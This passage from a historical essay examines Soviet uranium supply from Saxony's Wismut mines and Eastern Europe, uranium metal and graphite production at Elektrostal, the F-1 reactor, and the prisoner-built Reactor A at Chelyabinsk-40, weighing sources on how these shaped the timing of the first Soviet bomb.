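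Mining started at Johanngeorgenstadt and Oberschlema in April 1946, seven months after the survey began. On 29 July the operation became the Saxon Mining Administration, with offices in Aue and headquarters in Moscow. In May 1947 the Soviet Union took ownership of the German mining companies, and on 2 July it registered the new enterprise as Wismut. The name is German for bismuth, a harmless metal found in the same veins. By the end of 1947 the Soviet Union had expropriated every mine in the area that might contain uranium. Most Soviet companies in occupied Germany came under an administration for Soviet property there, but Wismut reported directly to the atomic authorities in Moscow.

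The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational health, notes that the legal basis for taking the uranium was reparations, as part of what Germany owed the Soviet Union for the war. Unlike at Jáchymov, the Soviet Union did not have to buy the ore, and most of the cost fell on the economy of the occupation zone. No German authority could limit how much Wismut mined or how many people it took. This control probably mattered as much as the geology. Soviet mining expanded fastest in Saxony, where the deposits turned out to be richer than in Bohemia and the Soviet Union did not need anyone's agreement.

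Major General Mikhail Maltsev headed Wismut until 1951. He was an NKVD engineer who had previously run the coal-mining camps at Vorkuta, in the Russian Arctic. According to Висмутяне, Soviet staff held all the management posts until 1953, and several thousand Soviet soldiers also worked at the company in some of the early years. Maltsev closed off the mining region, and until mid-1947 even German labour officials from elsewhere in the zone could not enter it.

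### Conscripts and volunteers

Saxony had few experienced miners to spare, so the Soviet administration ordered German labour offices to supply workers. In March 1948 a West Berlin newspaper printed a letter in which a young man told his father, "I have been conscripted into a living grave." *A Gulag in the Erzgebirge?* (2015), a study of the labour offices' records, reports that all the occupying powers conscripted labour, especially for mining. But by mid-1947 North Rhine-Westphalia, the centre of West German coal mining, was down to 1,100 conscripts, while the Soviet zone still had 34,000. In July 1948 conscripts made up 60% of the workforce in the uranium mines, compared with 4.9% in most industries of the Soviet zone. Their share in the mines fell sharply in 1949.

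Historians disagree about when compulsion ended. Some argue that new regulations largely stopped it in June 1948, while others think recruitment shifted towards volunteers that year but indirect pressure continued. Evidence from 1949 and early 1950 supports the second view. The CIA's *Information on Uranium Mining in East Germany* (1950) includes a statement by a former recruiter, who held public meetings to attract workers. He had no quota himself, but the labour offices did, and those in Kamenz and Bautzen each had to provide 300 men every three months.

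The same man reported that a miner earned 500 to 1,240 marks a month including bonuses, and a chief master miner as much as 3,000. A dispatcher, who counted the loaded wagons, earned 200 to 300. People could still cross into the western zones fairly easily, and many conscripts did. Maltsev could not hold his workforce in place as he had at Vorkuta, so he had to pay such wages to get people to stay.

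Wismut's workforce grew very quickly. *Uranium Mines*, a newspaper report from January 1948, estimated it at nearly 100,000 men and women, based on the accounts of miners who had fled. Висмутяне gives a figure of 198,000 Germans for 1950, and the company's chronology gives about 200,000 workers for 1950 and 1951. Wismut produced around 6 kg of uranium per employee in 1950. Combine No. 6 in Central Asia produced 0.7 kg per employee in 1946, but many of its employees were still building the mines that year.

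The miners lacked proper equipment and worked about 200 hours a month. They drilled dry, which filled the tunnels with quartz dust, and had no artificial ventilation to carry off the radon. The ILO Encyclopaedia estimates that a Wismut miner's yearly exposure to radon's decay products was between 30 and 300 working level months up to 1955, compared with 1 to 4 in the late 1970s and 1980s. From 1952 to 1990 the company's health service recorded 14,733 cases of disease from quartz dust and 5,276 cancers or precancerous growths from radiation. At least 6,500 former employees had died of radiation-induced lung cancer by the time the encyclopaedia appeared.

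A Wismut health report, again cited in the encyclopaedia, lists 1,281 fatal accidents and 20,000 injuries or other damage to health in the second half of 1949. Even if we use the larger workforce of 1950, this would mean about 13 deaths a year for every 1,000 employees, roughly ten times the rate in American coal mines at the time. The report may have included deaths from other causes. Conditions were certainly bad, but the number of deaths needs support from a second source.

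### Rich veins in poor rock

Wismut's ore was on average poorer than Central Asia's. One of the CIA's informants had worked in the laboratory of a processing plant at Aue, where the incoming ore contained 0.01% to 0.018% uranium, compared with an average of 0.07% in Central Asia. The plant ground the ore, dissolved the uranium in weak hydrochloric acid and recovered it as a solid by adding lime or soda lye. One department was supposed to make 200 kg of concentrate a day from more than 100 tonnes of ore. The concentrate was 1.6% to 1.8% uranium, so 200 kg contained about 3.4 kg. At that rate the department produced roughly a tonne of uranium a year, while Wismut as a whole produced 768 tonnes in 1949.

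Most of the uranium must therefore have come from much richer material. Pitchblende in the Ore Mountains occurs in narrow veins, and miners could pick out the best pieces by hand. Another informant said these pieces went uncrushed, in ordinary goods wagons, from Oberschlema to Brest on the Soviet border, while poorer ore went to processing plants in Saxony. In October 1949 three or four trains left for Brest, each with about 40 wagons carrying 15 to 20 tonnes, for a total of 1,800 to 3,200 tonnes of ore. If this had contained all of Wismut's average monthly output of 64 tonnes of uranium, the ore would have been 2% to 3.6% uranium. The true figure was lower, since part of the output left as concentrate, but the best Saxon ore may well have been comparable to Congolese ore.

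These veins help explain why adding workers achieved results in Saxony that it could not in Central Asia. A larger workforce could open more veins at once, and a tonne of sorted pitchblende could yield as much uranium as dozens of tonnes of Central Asian rock. Saxony also had railways, towns and a dense population to recruit from. To mine faster, Wismut gave up safety more than anything else.

### Bulgaria, Poland and Romania

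Bulgaria was briefly the largest foreign supplier. Bulgarian National Radio's *New uranium fever in Bulgaria* reports that Germans first extracted uranium in the country in 1938 and gave up a year later. Their mine was at Buhovo, near Sofia. Mining resumed under Soviet influence after the war, and all the output went to the Soviet Union. Bulgaria supplied 26.6 tonnes in 1946, more than Saxony or Jáchymov, but only 7.6 tonnes in 1947. The 1946 figure may include ore that miners had dug earlier, or ore from the part of the deposit that was easiest to mine.

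Polish uranium came from Lower Silesia, which had been German until 1945. Deliveries began at 2.3 tonnes in 1947 and passed 40 tonnes in 1949. Romania had a large deposit at Băița, in the west of the country, but it does not appear in the production figures before 1951 and cannot have mattered for the first bomb. Brumme (2025), in *Uranium Mining in Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria, Romania, Hungary and Poland 1945–1990*, concludes that over the Cold War these mines allowed the Soviet Union to conserve its own deposits at the expense of the countries that supplied it. In the 1940s the Soviet Union could not yet conserve its ore, because its own mines could not have met the demand alone.

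### Output by country

The *Chronik der Wismut*, the source of the usual Soviet figures for 1945 and 1946, also gives output for the other countries. It has 2,738 pages by 116 German former employees of Wismut and was issued on CD-ROM. Висмутяне praise it as objective. It is probably most reliable for Germany, since its contributors knew the company from inside. Its figures for the other countries must come from other people's records. All figures are in tonnes of uranium.

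| Year | Soviet Union | East Germany | Czechoslovakia | Bulgaria | Poland | Total | German share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 14.6 | – | – | – | – | 14.6 | – |
| 1946 | 50.0 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 26.6 | – | 109.6 | 14% |
| 1947 | 129.3 | 150.0 | 49.1 | 7.6 | 2.3 | 338.3 | 44% |
| 1948 | 182.5 | 321.2 | 103.2 | 18.2 | 9.3 | 634.4 | 51% |
| 1949 | 278.6 | 767.8 | 147.3 | 30.3 | 43.3 | 1,267.3 | 61% |
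| 1950 | 416.9 | 1,224.0 | 281.4 | 70.9 | 63.6 | 2,056.8 | 60% |

Soviet project documents provide a check on the foreign columns for 1946. They put that year's supply from abroad at 62 tonnes, and the chronicle's figures add up to 59.6. The company's current chronology gives 17.2 tonnes for Saxony instead of 15, which would raise the sum to 61.8. That is close enough to suggest that 17.2 is the better figure and that the Bulgarian and Czechoslovak numbers are sound. For 1947, *Wismut region, Germany*, a web page by campaigners against nuclear hazards, gives 145 tonnes instead of 150. Neither this difference nor the one for Saxony in 1946 affects the argument.

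The uranium supply from all the mines roughly tripled in 1947 and then doubled in each of the next two years. More than half of the uranium came from outside the Soviet Union in 1946, and four-fifths did by 1950.

### Supply against need

Finding out how long ore could have delayed the bomb requires comparing these totals, plus the captured stock, with what the reactors consumed. At the start of 1946, the project had 220 tonnes from Germany and Czechoslovakia. The table above does not include that amount.

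Not all of this uranium became reactor fuel. Central Asian mills lost 44% of the uranium fed into them, and refining and machining wasted more. It is also unclear whether the chronicle counts uranium in the ore or in the finished concentrate. A deliberately pessimistic estimate is that half of the mined uranium and 80% of the captured stock ended up in usable rods, and that mined uranium took a year to become rods. These figures are rough assumptions, not recorded values, chosen to favour the conclusion that ore was the limit. They do not account for whether the metalworks could handle the volume.

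On the demand side, F-1 took 46 tonnes and Reactor A took 150, using the higher of the two published figures. The estimate for replacement fuel assumes that Reactor A consumed a tonne a day without interruption from 22 June 1948. The figures are cumulative, in tonnes, and those for mid-year assume that half of the year's output came in the first six months.

| Date | All uranium obtained | Usable in rods, pessimistic estimate | Needed by the reactors |
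|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1946 | 344 | 183 | 46 |
| End of 1947 | 683 | 238 | 46 |
| June 1948, Reactor A starts | 1,000 | 323 | 196 |
| End of 1948 | 1,317 | 407 | 388 |
| June 1949 | 1,951 | 566 | 569 |

The total for the end of 1946 is 8 tonnes higher than the one used for the captured stocks because the chronicle's figure for mining that year is slightly higher than the figure in the project's documents.

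Under the pessimistic assumptions, the project had enough uranium for both reactors in about the spring of 1947, instead of the autumn of 1945. Ore could therefore have been the limiting factor only until then. A shortage of ore cannot explain the further wait of more than a year before Reactor A started.

The margin in the last two columns is thin from the end of 1948 and gone by June 1949. There was probably no real shortage of replacement fuel then, because the estimate assumes both heavy losses and a reactor that never shut down. If the losses had been 30% instead of 50%, for example, the mines and the captured stock would have provided more than 700 tonnes of rods by June 1949. Still, the thin margin shows why the planners kept expanding the mines after the first reactor was full. They also needed uranium for enrichment and later reactors.

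The mines abroad made little difference to the start of Reactor A. With only captured stock and Soviet ore, the pessimistic estimate for June 1948 falls from 323 to about 241 tonnes, which would still have been enough for both reactors. By the end of 1948, however, the project would have had only about 273 of the 388 tonnes it needed. Reactor A would have received about half of a second load before it had to slow down or wait.

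### Whose uranium was in the first bomb?

Several suppliers claim that their uranium was used in the first Soviet bomb. Wismut's chronology states that the bomb used uranium from the Ore Mountains, and according to Висмутяне, the company made the main contribution. Bulgarian experts cited by BNR say that the uranium came from Buhovo.

If uranium took a year to get from mine to fuel rod, the uranium in Reactor A's first load was mined by about the middle of 1947. By then Wismut had mined some 90 tonnes. If the metalworks had mixed all its material evenly, Saxon ore would have made up 14% to 18% of the load, depending on the losses, and Bulgarian ore 5% or 6%. The captured stock would have been the largest component, at 43% to 54%. But the Soviet factories had the captured oxide first and probably used it first, which would make Wismut's share smaller. A second load, made from uranium mined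 by the end of 1947, could have been as much as a quarter Saxon.

Some of the plutonium in RDS-1 may well have been made from uranium mined in Saxony, but Wismut was not the main source and the bomb did not depend on it. The captured stock alone would have left about 130 tonnes of fuel after losses and the 46 tonnes for F-1. That matches the lower published figure for a full load of Reactor A, and making the plutonium for one bomb needed only about 80 tonnes of that fuel.

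Wismut's ore mattered far more for the bombs that followed. About half of the uranium it had produced by the day of the test was mined in 1949, too late to pass through a reactor and a separation plant by August. Loewe-Hannatzsch's statement that the Saxon mines closed the "uranium gap" with the United States describes the 1950s better than the race to the first test. In 1950 the Soviet Union received enough uranium from all its sources to fill Reactor A about fourteen times, and Wismut provided three-fifths of it. Wismut's *State within the GDR state* puts the company's output over 45 years at 216,350 tonnes, of which less than 1% dates from before 1950.

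## Pure metal and pure graphite: Elektrostal and the F-1 reactor

The reactors needed uranium as metal, not oxide powder, and both the metal and the graphite around it had to be free of elements that few other industries had any reason to remove. Boron was the worst of these. A boron nucleus is roughly 200,000 times as likely as a carbon nucleus to absorb a slow neutron, so one gram of boron in a tonne of graphite raises the number of neutrons the graphite absorbs by about a quarter, and four grams doubles it. F-1, the first Soviet reactor, contained about 400 tonnes of graphite. With 1.6 kg of boron spread through that graphite, the reactor would not have worked however much uranium was added.

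Uranium tolerates more boron than graphite does because it absorbs many more neutrons itself, but the limit was still far below anything Soviet factories had achieved. The chemical industry made few high-purity chemicals, and boron from the glass and enamel of its vessels contaminated whatever was processed in them. In *Notes on the History of the First Atomic Reactor in the USSR*, Emelyanov describes specialists arguing over how many "foreign atoms" to allow per million atoms of uranium.

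### The munitions works at Elektrostal

Zinaida Ershova, a radiochemist at the State Institute of Rare Metals in Moscow, made the first kilogram of Soviet uranium metal in late 1944. *История завода. Героические страницы* (2023), the Elektrostal plant's own history, describes her reporting the result that December to a commission under Beria. He wrongly declared it the first uranium metal in the world and decided that pilot production could start at Plant No. 12, a munitions works at Elektrostal. The Americans had uranium metal by 1942, and the CIA's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* notes that Auer had made it for the German project.

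The plant had produced more than 240 million munitions during the war, and its staff knew nothing about uranium. Stalin transferred it to the First Chief Directorate on 30 August 1945. Workers removed the old machinery and set up a pilot plant in the existing buildings. A larger copy, the "Big Plant", followed at the end of 1946.

Nikolaus Riehl, Auer's former chief scientist, had spent that summer looking for a uranium factory site in central Russia and the Volga region. The search ended quickly after Hiroshima, and his group moved to Elektrostal. Oleynikov counts only 14 German specialists in the group, at a plant that had nearly 10,000 workers by 1950. Günter Wirths took charge of the chemistry, and another colleague, Ortmann, took charge of melting and casting. Riehl spoke fluent Russian because he had grown up in St Petersburg, and he sat on the uranium section of the directorate's scientific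 council.

The first equipment was German too. Riehl recalled that Avraamy Zavenyagin, who oversaw the Germans' work, visited the laboratory and asked the Russian workmen where each piece of apparatus came from. Each time they answered that it was war booty from Germany, and when a rat ran past, Zavenyagin said, "That clearly is ours." A large vacuum furnace had gone to Krasnoyarsk in Siberia by mistake, and Zavenyagin sent a cargo plane to fetch it.

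The plant melted its first uranium on 31 October 1945, two months after Stalin's order. The staff purified uranium oxide, heated it with calcium to produce metal, then melted the metal under vacuum and cast it. Auer had used the same method in Germany. Nobody in the Soviet Union produced calcium metal industrially, so from November 1945 to September 1946 aircraft brought it from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in Germany, a supply that Western intelligence later tried to track. Specialists from Elektrostal went to Bitterfeld to learn how to make it. They produced their first calcium in October or November 1946, but the country kept importing it until 1950.

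### Changes of method

Auer purified uranium by crystallising it repeatedly, leaving some of the impurities behind in the liquid each time, but this was slow. Riehl found a faster method in the Russian translation of *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the American bomb project, which the United States had published in August 1945. The Americans used ether, which dissolves uranium nitrate and leaves most impurities in the water. The book did not give full instructions, so Wirths and a colleague, Herbert Thieme, worked out the process themselves. They ordered the equipment from a ceramics factory in Thuringia because no Soviet factory could make it. The new process was ready to run by June 1946.

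The next change was to make the metal from uranium tetrafluoride instead of oxide. A scientist from NII-9, the uranium institute in Moscow, suggested this without explaining where the idea came from, and Riehl assumed the source was espionage. Oleynikov also reports a Russian account that the State Institute of Rare Metals had experimented with tetrafluoride in 1944 and had the method ready by 1946. Both could be true, since intelligence may have encouraged the directorate to adopt something its own chemists had already tried. Wirths and the plant's chief engineer, Yuri Golovanov, together adapted the method for production. It became the main method only in 1947, so most of the metal in F-1 probably came from the older oxide process.

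A Soviet metallurgical plant also soon replaced the Germans' furnace with a much better induction furnace. This was one of the clearer cases of Soviet equipment being better than imported equipment.

### From kilograms to tonnes

The plant's history gives deliveries at several dates. The rates for late 1946 and 1950 are commonly repeated estimates, and the monthly averages are calculated from the other columns.

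| Period | Uranium metal | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1944, Moscow laboratory | About 1 kg | – |
| November–December 1945 | 137 kg | 0.07 tonnes |
| January–May 1946 | 4.8 tonnes delivered by 28 May | 1 tonne |
| June–October 1946 | 36 tonnes delivered by October | 6–7 tonnes |
| Last quarter of 1946 | About 3 tonnes a week | 13 tonnes |
| January 1947–June 1948 | About 150 tonnes for Reactor A | 8–9 tonnes |
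| 1950 | About 1 tonne a day | 30 tonnes |

The table treats the 36 tonnes as a running total. The plant's history also gives output after May 1946 as 1.5 to 1.8 tonnes a month, which cannot be right, because the total would then have been no more than 14 tonnes by the end of October. "Month" is probably a mistake for "week". Twenty weeks at 1.5 to 1.8 tonnes a week, added to the first 4.8 tonnes, would make 35 to 41 tonnes by mid-October.

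Output therefore rose about a hundredfold between the end of 1945 and the autumn of 1946. The average for Reactor A is lower than the rate at the end of 1946, so the estimate of three tonnes a week may describe a few good weeks. Reactor A's fuel was also harder to make because each piece needed a watertight aluminium jacket, and the plant set up a workshop for that only at the end of 1946.

### The boron scare of November 1946

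Small amounts of boron constantly got into the uranium from the enamel of the vessels and the graphite of the casting moulds. In November 1946, with F-1 nearly ready, the boron concentration rose to almost a hundred times the limit. Investigators suspected the German calcium, the crucibles and the moulds. They concluded that the Moscow graphite plant had sent a batch of mould linings without treating them with chlorine as usual.

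Riehl gave another explanation, that the boron came from the shed where Auer had stored its uranium oxide. The shed had earlier held boric acid, and the NKVD men who cleared it in 1945 had swept up everything on the floor, including dirt. He wrote that the idea "eased the mood", which is plausible because the plant was under Beria's supervision and a bad batch could look like sabotage. An untreated batch of graphite better explains the sudden jump. The plant had been using German oxide for a year without contamination on this scale, and the ether process should have removed most of the boron from the oxide before it reached the furnace.

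### Graphite from Moscow

The Soviet graphite industry was about ten years old. Emelyanov dates its first products on a modern scale to 1935, at an electrode factory in Chelyabinsk that later trained staff for the country's other electrode plants. Electrodes carry current into electric furnaces, and a little boron in them does no harm. For the reactor, the Moscow electrode plant had to make graphite that looked the same but was far purer.

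The job of organising this went to Efim Slavsky, a deputy minister for non-ferrous metals who had run aluminium production during the war. Aluminium smelters use large quantities of carbon electrodes, so he knew the industry that made them. Kuzin (2019), in *Periodic Table of chemical elements and Soviet atomic project*, writes that Beria introduced Slavsky to Kurchatov in September 1945, that Kurchatov asked him for a batch of ultrapure graphite, and that Slavsky and his colleagues solved the problem quickly. The chlorine treatment was evidently a large part of the solution. At high temperature, chlorine combines with boron to form a gas, which escapes from the graphite.

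If all of F-1's graphite was made after that meeting, the plant produced 400 tonnes in at most fifteen months, or about 27 tonnes a month. Reactor A then needed 1,050 tonnes, which would have taken more than three years at that rate. Graphite production, like metal production, therefore had to expand after F-1.

The German project had faced the same problem and turned to heavy water. Waltham (1998), in *An Early History of Heavy Water*, gives the usual explanation, that Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured impure graphite and concluded that carbon itself absorbed too many neutrons. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject the idea that a mistake by Bothe decided the matter. They show that German and American physicists both used an incorrect value for how carbon scatters neutrons, so neither side's measurements were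 reliable. But the Americans had exceptionally pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite. Bothe's graphite, from Siemens, contained more boron than any that Enrico Fermi considered for the first American reactor, and was unusable in a reactor. On this account, giving up graphite was reasonable for a country at war without a supply of pure coke.

### Building F-1

A chain reaction in natural uranium needs a large pile as well as pure materials, because neutrons escape through the surface and a bigger pile loses a smaller share of them. Soviet scientists calculated that they would need 25 to 50 tonnes of uranium metal and several hundred tonnes of graphite. F-1 used 46 tonnes of uranium, near the top of that range. Fermi's pile, which started in Chicago on 2 December 1942, contained 40 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide and 385 tonnes of graphite, by Waltham's figures. The Soviet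 Union repeated the experiment at almost the same size four years later.

Convicts helped build the reactor and its building on the grounds of Laboratory No. 2. *Музей – реактор Ф-1*, a plan for turning the building into a museum, shows the pile in a pit seven metres below ground. Workers began assembling it on 15 November 1946. As such a pile grows, a neutron source inside it produces rising neutron counts, from which physicists can estimate the size at which the reaction will sustain itself. The stacking took 40 days, at an average of about 10 tonnes of graphite a day.

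On 25 December Kurchatov started F-1, the first reactor in Europe, raising the control rod himself and measuring its travel by knots in a rope. ATOMICA (2000), a Japanese encyclopaedia of nuclear energy, describes the clicks from a loudspeaker quickening until they merged into a steady hum. He stopped at 100 watts because nobody knew how the pile would behave at higher power. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The World's Oldest Operating Reactor* gives the power as 10 watts, and puts the start at six in the evening instead of four in the afternoon.

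As of October, the plant had delivered 36 of the 46 tonnes of uranium, and the rest must have arrived while workers were preparing or building the stack. Metal production therefore determined, or nearly determined, when F-1 could start.

Fermi had filled much of his pile with oxide because metal was scarce. Kurchatov might have started F-1 earlier by doing the same, if his graphite was pure enough to make up for the poorer fuel. But Reactor A could not run on loose oxide, and producing metal for F-1 gave Elektrostal a year's practice before the larger order for Reactor A.

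### What F-1 was for

F-1 made plutonium too slowly to supply a bomb. Even at its later power of 24 kilowatts, it produced about 0.024 grams a day, and would have needed some 730 years to make the 6.4 kg in RDS-1. Chemists at NII-9 did use its irradiated uranium to practise extracting plutonium. On 18 December 1947 Ershova's laboratory extracted 73 micrograms of a plutonium compound from this uranium, the first Soviet sample large enough to weigh.

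For Reactor A, F-1's more useful work was testing materials. Chemists struggle to detect one part of boron in a million, and they have to test for each impurity separately. A reactor responds to the combined neutron absorption of all the impurities. Operators place a sample in the core and measure how far they have to move a control rod to keep the power steady, which immediately shows whether the sample absorbs too many neutrons. F-1's staff could therefore check batches of uranium and graphite before the material went to the Urals, where a bad batch would have been much harder to find and remove.

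The Americans had built a small reactor, the 305, for the same purpose at Hanford in 1944. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, F-1 was "apparently" based on it, presumably with the help of espionage. That is possible, but a resemblance is weak evidence, because two teams building low-power test reactors from natural uranium and graphite have few design choices and would arrive at similar designs anyway.

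### What American information could supply

The most valuable piece of American information was probably that graphite worked at all. According to Kovalchuk and colleagues, Kurchatov's 1940 review described two ways to achieve a chain reaction: natural uranium with heavy water, or enriched uranium with ordinary water or possibly carbon. He did not list natural uranium with graphite, the combination used in both F-1 and Reactor A. By 1943, after reading the intelligence reports, he was basing his plans on that combination.

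Because he knew that the Americans had made a graphite reactor work, he could also infer from disappointing measurements that the fault had to be in the sample and was worth fixing. Bothe, who lacked that knowledge, could reasonably conclude from the same results that graphite would not work.

According to Kuzin, the intelligence did not include the method for purifying the graphite. Even with the method, the project would have needed clean coke, chlorine equipment and a factory that treated every batch, and the trouble in November 1946 suggests how easily a batch could be missed. For uranium, Smyth's book identified ether as the solvent, but the project still needed ceramic vessels and calcium, and the staff at Elektrostal could not have learned from any American document what was contaminating their metal.

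Some uncertainty remained until the day F-1 started. Emelyanov quotes a 1955 lecture by the physicist Vasily Fursov, who said that there had been "no absolute certainty" of success and that building the reactor was an experiment. Fursov could hardly have mentioned espionage in public, so he may have exaggerated the doubt about whether a reactor could work in principle, but there was real doubt about whether Soviet uranium and graphite were good enough.

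### Six to twelve months

*Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program*, a secret CIA assessment from the mid-1950s, concludes that the Germans at Elektrostal were instrumental in developing uranium metal production and probably accelerated it by "6 to 12 months in 1946".

According to Burr (2018), in *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*, the estimate rests entirely on interviews with scientists who had returned from the Soviet Union. This is an obvious weakness, because people tend to remember their own work as important. The Germans were also badly placed to judge what would have happened without them because, according to the assessment itself, the Soviet authorities ran parallel groups of Soviet scientists and seldom showed the Germans their results. Riehl, for example, took the tetrafluoride method for stolen American knowledge, but he may not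 have known what the Institute of Rare Metals had done in 1944.

Russian accounts have the opposite bias. Emelyanov does not mention the Germans and attributes the pure uranium to Soviet institutes and their trained staff. Soviet officials also maintained that the Germans were few and mostly second-rate. Kuzin writes that Ershova had already developed the technology for uranium metal by 1945, using magnesium. But Elektrostal used calcium, which it had to import, and its output in the last two months of 1945 was 137 kg. Ershova had shown that Soviet chemists could make the metal, but her method does not seem to have solved the problem of making it by the tonne.

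The government's awards after the 1949 test are hard to reconcile with that. Riehl became a Hero of Socialist Labour, one of the state's highest honours, and received a first-class Stalin Prize. Oleynikov lists only one other Hero at the plant, its director, while the plant's history counts three in all. Wirths, Thieme and Golovanov received second-class prizes. The list was secret, so it had no propaganda value. Soviet scientists had complained that Zavenyagin preferred his Germans' advice, which gave him an interest in showing that they had been worth the expense, but that probably cannot explain an honour of this rank.

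It is therefore believable that metal production was sped up by six to twelve months, though this saving should not be credited only to the 14 specialists. Much of it came from Auer's equipment and the calcium from Bitterfeld, which the Soviet Union could have taken without taking Riehl. The saving also cannot simply be added to the year that Kurchatov thought the captured uranium had saved. The oxide and the ability to make metal from it were useless without each other, so the two estimates largely cover the same months.

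A delay in the metal would have delayed F-1's start by about as long. The effect on Reactor A depends on how early the plant could finish the fuel. At 13 tonnes a month, it could have finished the 150 tonnes by the end of 1947, about six months before the reactor started. A six-month delay would then not have held up the reactor, and a twelve-month delay would have held it up by about six months. If the plant was still delivering fuel in the spring of 1948, as the lower average implies, nearly all of the delay would have carried over to the reactor, provided the reactor was otherwise ready.

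## Reactor A at Chelyabinsk-40, 1946 to 1949

Late fuel could have delayed Reactor A only if the rest of the reactor was ready first. Stalin wanted it running by 7 November 1947, the thirtieth anniversary of the October Revolution. It first sustained a chain reaction in June 1948, seven months late, and had to shut down in January 1949 for repairs that lasted until spring.

### The site and the builders

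Chelyabinsk-40 stood on the southeast shore of Lake Kyzyltash, in the eastern Urals, about 15 km from the town of Kyshtym. The reactor needed a great deal of cold water, and Cochran and Norris's *A First Look at the Soviet Bomb Complex* describes how pumps took it directly from the lake and sent it once through the core. A later working paper by Cochran and Norris cites posters on the walls of the reactor building that date the first inspection of the site to October 1945, the finished design to February 1946 and the government's order to build to April.

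The builders put the reactor in a deep pit, partly to protect it from American bombers. Soldiers started the digging and prisoners built the walls, according to a former soldier quoted by the dissident biologist Zhores Medvedev. Many of the soldiers had been prisoners of war in Germany, and the army did not let them go home. The same witness said that their food and barracks depended on who had freed them, and that men freed by the Americans got the worst of both.

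Estimates of the workforce differ widely. Cochran and Norris repeat a report of 70,000 inmates from 12 labour camps. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb*, also by Medvedev, quotes a CIA document that gives about 60,000 convicts and 25,000 soldiers who had served under General Vlasov on the German side. But the document describes the area in 1956, when the site had several more reactors. Medvedev, in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, gives lower figures with dates attached:

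- July 1946: the first 10,000 prisoners arrive from camps around Chelyabinsk;
- end of 1947: 20,376 prisoners;
- 1948: 45,000 builders of all kinds, including soldiers.

These are the best figures for the reactor. The 70,000 may be everyone who passed through the camps over several years, or a count from the 1950s. The whole atomic industry had hundreds of thousands of workers by the late 1940s, according to Holloway's (2004) review of *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* by Arkadii Kruglov, who worked in the industry.

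Secrecy was so strict that Boris Brokhovich, later the plant's director, headed the construction office's equipment department without knowing what he was helping to build. From August 1949 the authorities shipped many of the builders, including some who had finished their sentences, to mines in the Magadan region on the Pacific coast, where they could tell nobody what they had seen.

### Seven months late

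*Трагедия И. В. Курчатова* ("The Tragedy of I. V. Kurchatov"; Brokhovich, 1997) describes how construction fell behind schedule. Beria visited in the middle of 1947, blamed the builders and replaced their commander. In July Efim Slavsky, who had organised the graphite supply, took over as director of the plant. The reactor was still unfinished in November. Beria returned at the end of that month, blamed Slavsky, and replaced him as director with Boris Muzrukov, the head of a large engineering works in the Urals. Slavsky stayed on as chief engineer. Early in June 1948 Muzrukov, Slavsky and Kurchatov accepted the reactor for loading before the paperwork was complete.

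Beria's dismissals are evidence of whom he blamed for the delay, but they don't establish its cause. The fuel figures give a rough check on how much of it was due to construction. At its best rate, Elektrostal would have finished a load of about 125 tonnes by mid-October 1947, in which case construction caused the entire delay. At its average rate, it would have finished in about March 1948, and construction would account for only the last two or three months.

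In both cases the fuel was ready before the building, unless much of it arrived in the final weeks. One hint that it did is Cochran and Norris's statement that the reactor took all the uranium then available in the country. That could well be true of finished rods, but not of uranium in all forms, because the project had obtained about 1,000 tonnes by then. Construction was probably the main constraint for most of the winter of 1947–48, with the metalworks a close second.

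### Hanford on its side

Reactor A had 1,149 vertical channels and was designed for 100 megawatts, while Hanford's first production reactor had 2,004 horizontal tubes and a design power of 250 megawatts. Soviet engineers knew about the horizontal layout, and Beria generally preferred to copy what the Americans had shown to work, but the chief designer, Nikolai Dollezhal, and his colleagues got their way with the vertical one. Medvedev wrote in The Moscow Times that the first Soviet reactor was an almost exact copy of an American one, but that description does not fit Reactor A, whether or not it is true of F-1.

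At Hanford, workers pushed fresh rods into the front of a tube and the irradiated ones fell out at the back. In Reactor A the rods stood on top of one another in vertical tubes, which did not sag. When the operators opened the bottom of a tube, the rods dropped into a pool of water under the core.

Diakov describes the layout inside the 1,050-tonne graphite stack. Of the 1,149 channels, 17 held control rods and 8 were for experiments, which left 1,124 for fuel. In Soviet reactors of this type, most channels held 70 rods, each containing a uranium cylinder 34 mm across and 97 mm long. A cylinder of that size weighs about 1.67 kg, so the full load comes to

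1,124 channels × 70 rods × 1.67 kg = 131 tonnes of uranium.

This agrees well with Diakov's 120 to 130 tonnes and suggests that the 150 tonnes in some other accounts is too high or includes spares.

The cooling water ran through a 2 mm gap between the rods and the aluminium tube that lined each channel. The tube's wall was 1.65 mm thick. A slightly swollen rod could choke the flow in its channel, and a little corrosion could let water through the tube into the graphite. Heat output also varied widely between rods. At 100 megawatts the average rod gave off about 1.3 kilowatts, but the design allowed for up to 3.45 kilowatts in the central channels.

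The American example probably saved the most time by changing the order of the work. The design was complete in February 1946 and digging began that year, months before F-1 showed that Soviet uranium and graphite could sustain a chain reaction. Committing so much labour at that stage made sense only because Hanford had already worked. Without that knowledge, a cautious planner would have waited for F-1 and started in early 1947 instead of spring 1946. The Soviet designers also did not have to choose among possible coolants and fuel shapes, since Smyth's book had described Hanford as a water-cooled graphite reactor with uranium sealed in metal jackets.

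Copying did not shorten the construction. The first chain reaction came 26 months after the order of April 1946, while the Americans built their first Hanford reactor in about a year. Cochran and Norris give a building time of 18 months, which is right only if counted from the end of 1946.

It also did not prevent corrosion. From the start, Hanford's operators treated their cooling water with sodium dichromate, which protects aluminium. Diakov lists the same chemical among the improvements that followed a Soviet research programme begun in 1952. Either Soviet intelligence had missed this detail or nobody at the plant had appreciated its importance.

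### The first seven months

Sources differ by a few days on when the reactor started. Medvedev dates the first chain reaction to 8 June 1948 and Diakov to 10 June. Both may be right, since Kurchatov achieved a first chain reaction with part of the load before filling the reactor. Brokhovich says the reactor reached full power at 8 p.m. on 19 June, while Diakov's dates imply 22 June. Brokhovich's time is more precise, but his memoir has obvious mistakes, such as dating the bomb test to September.

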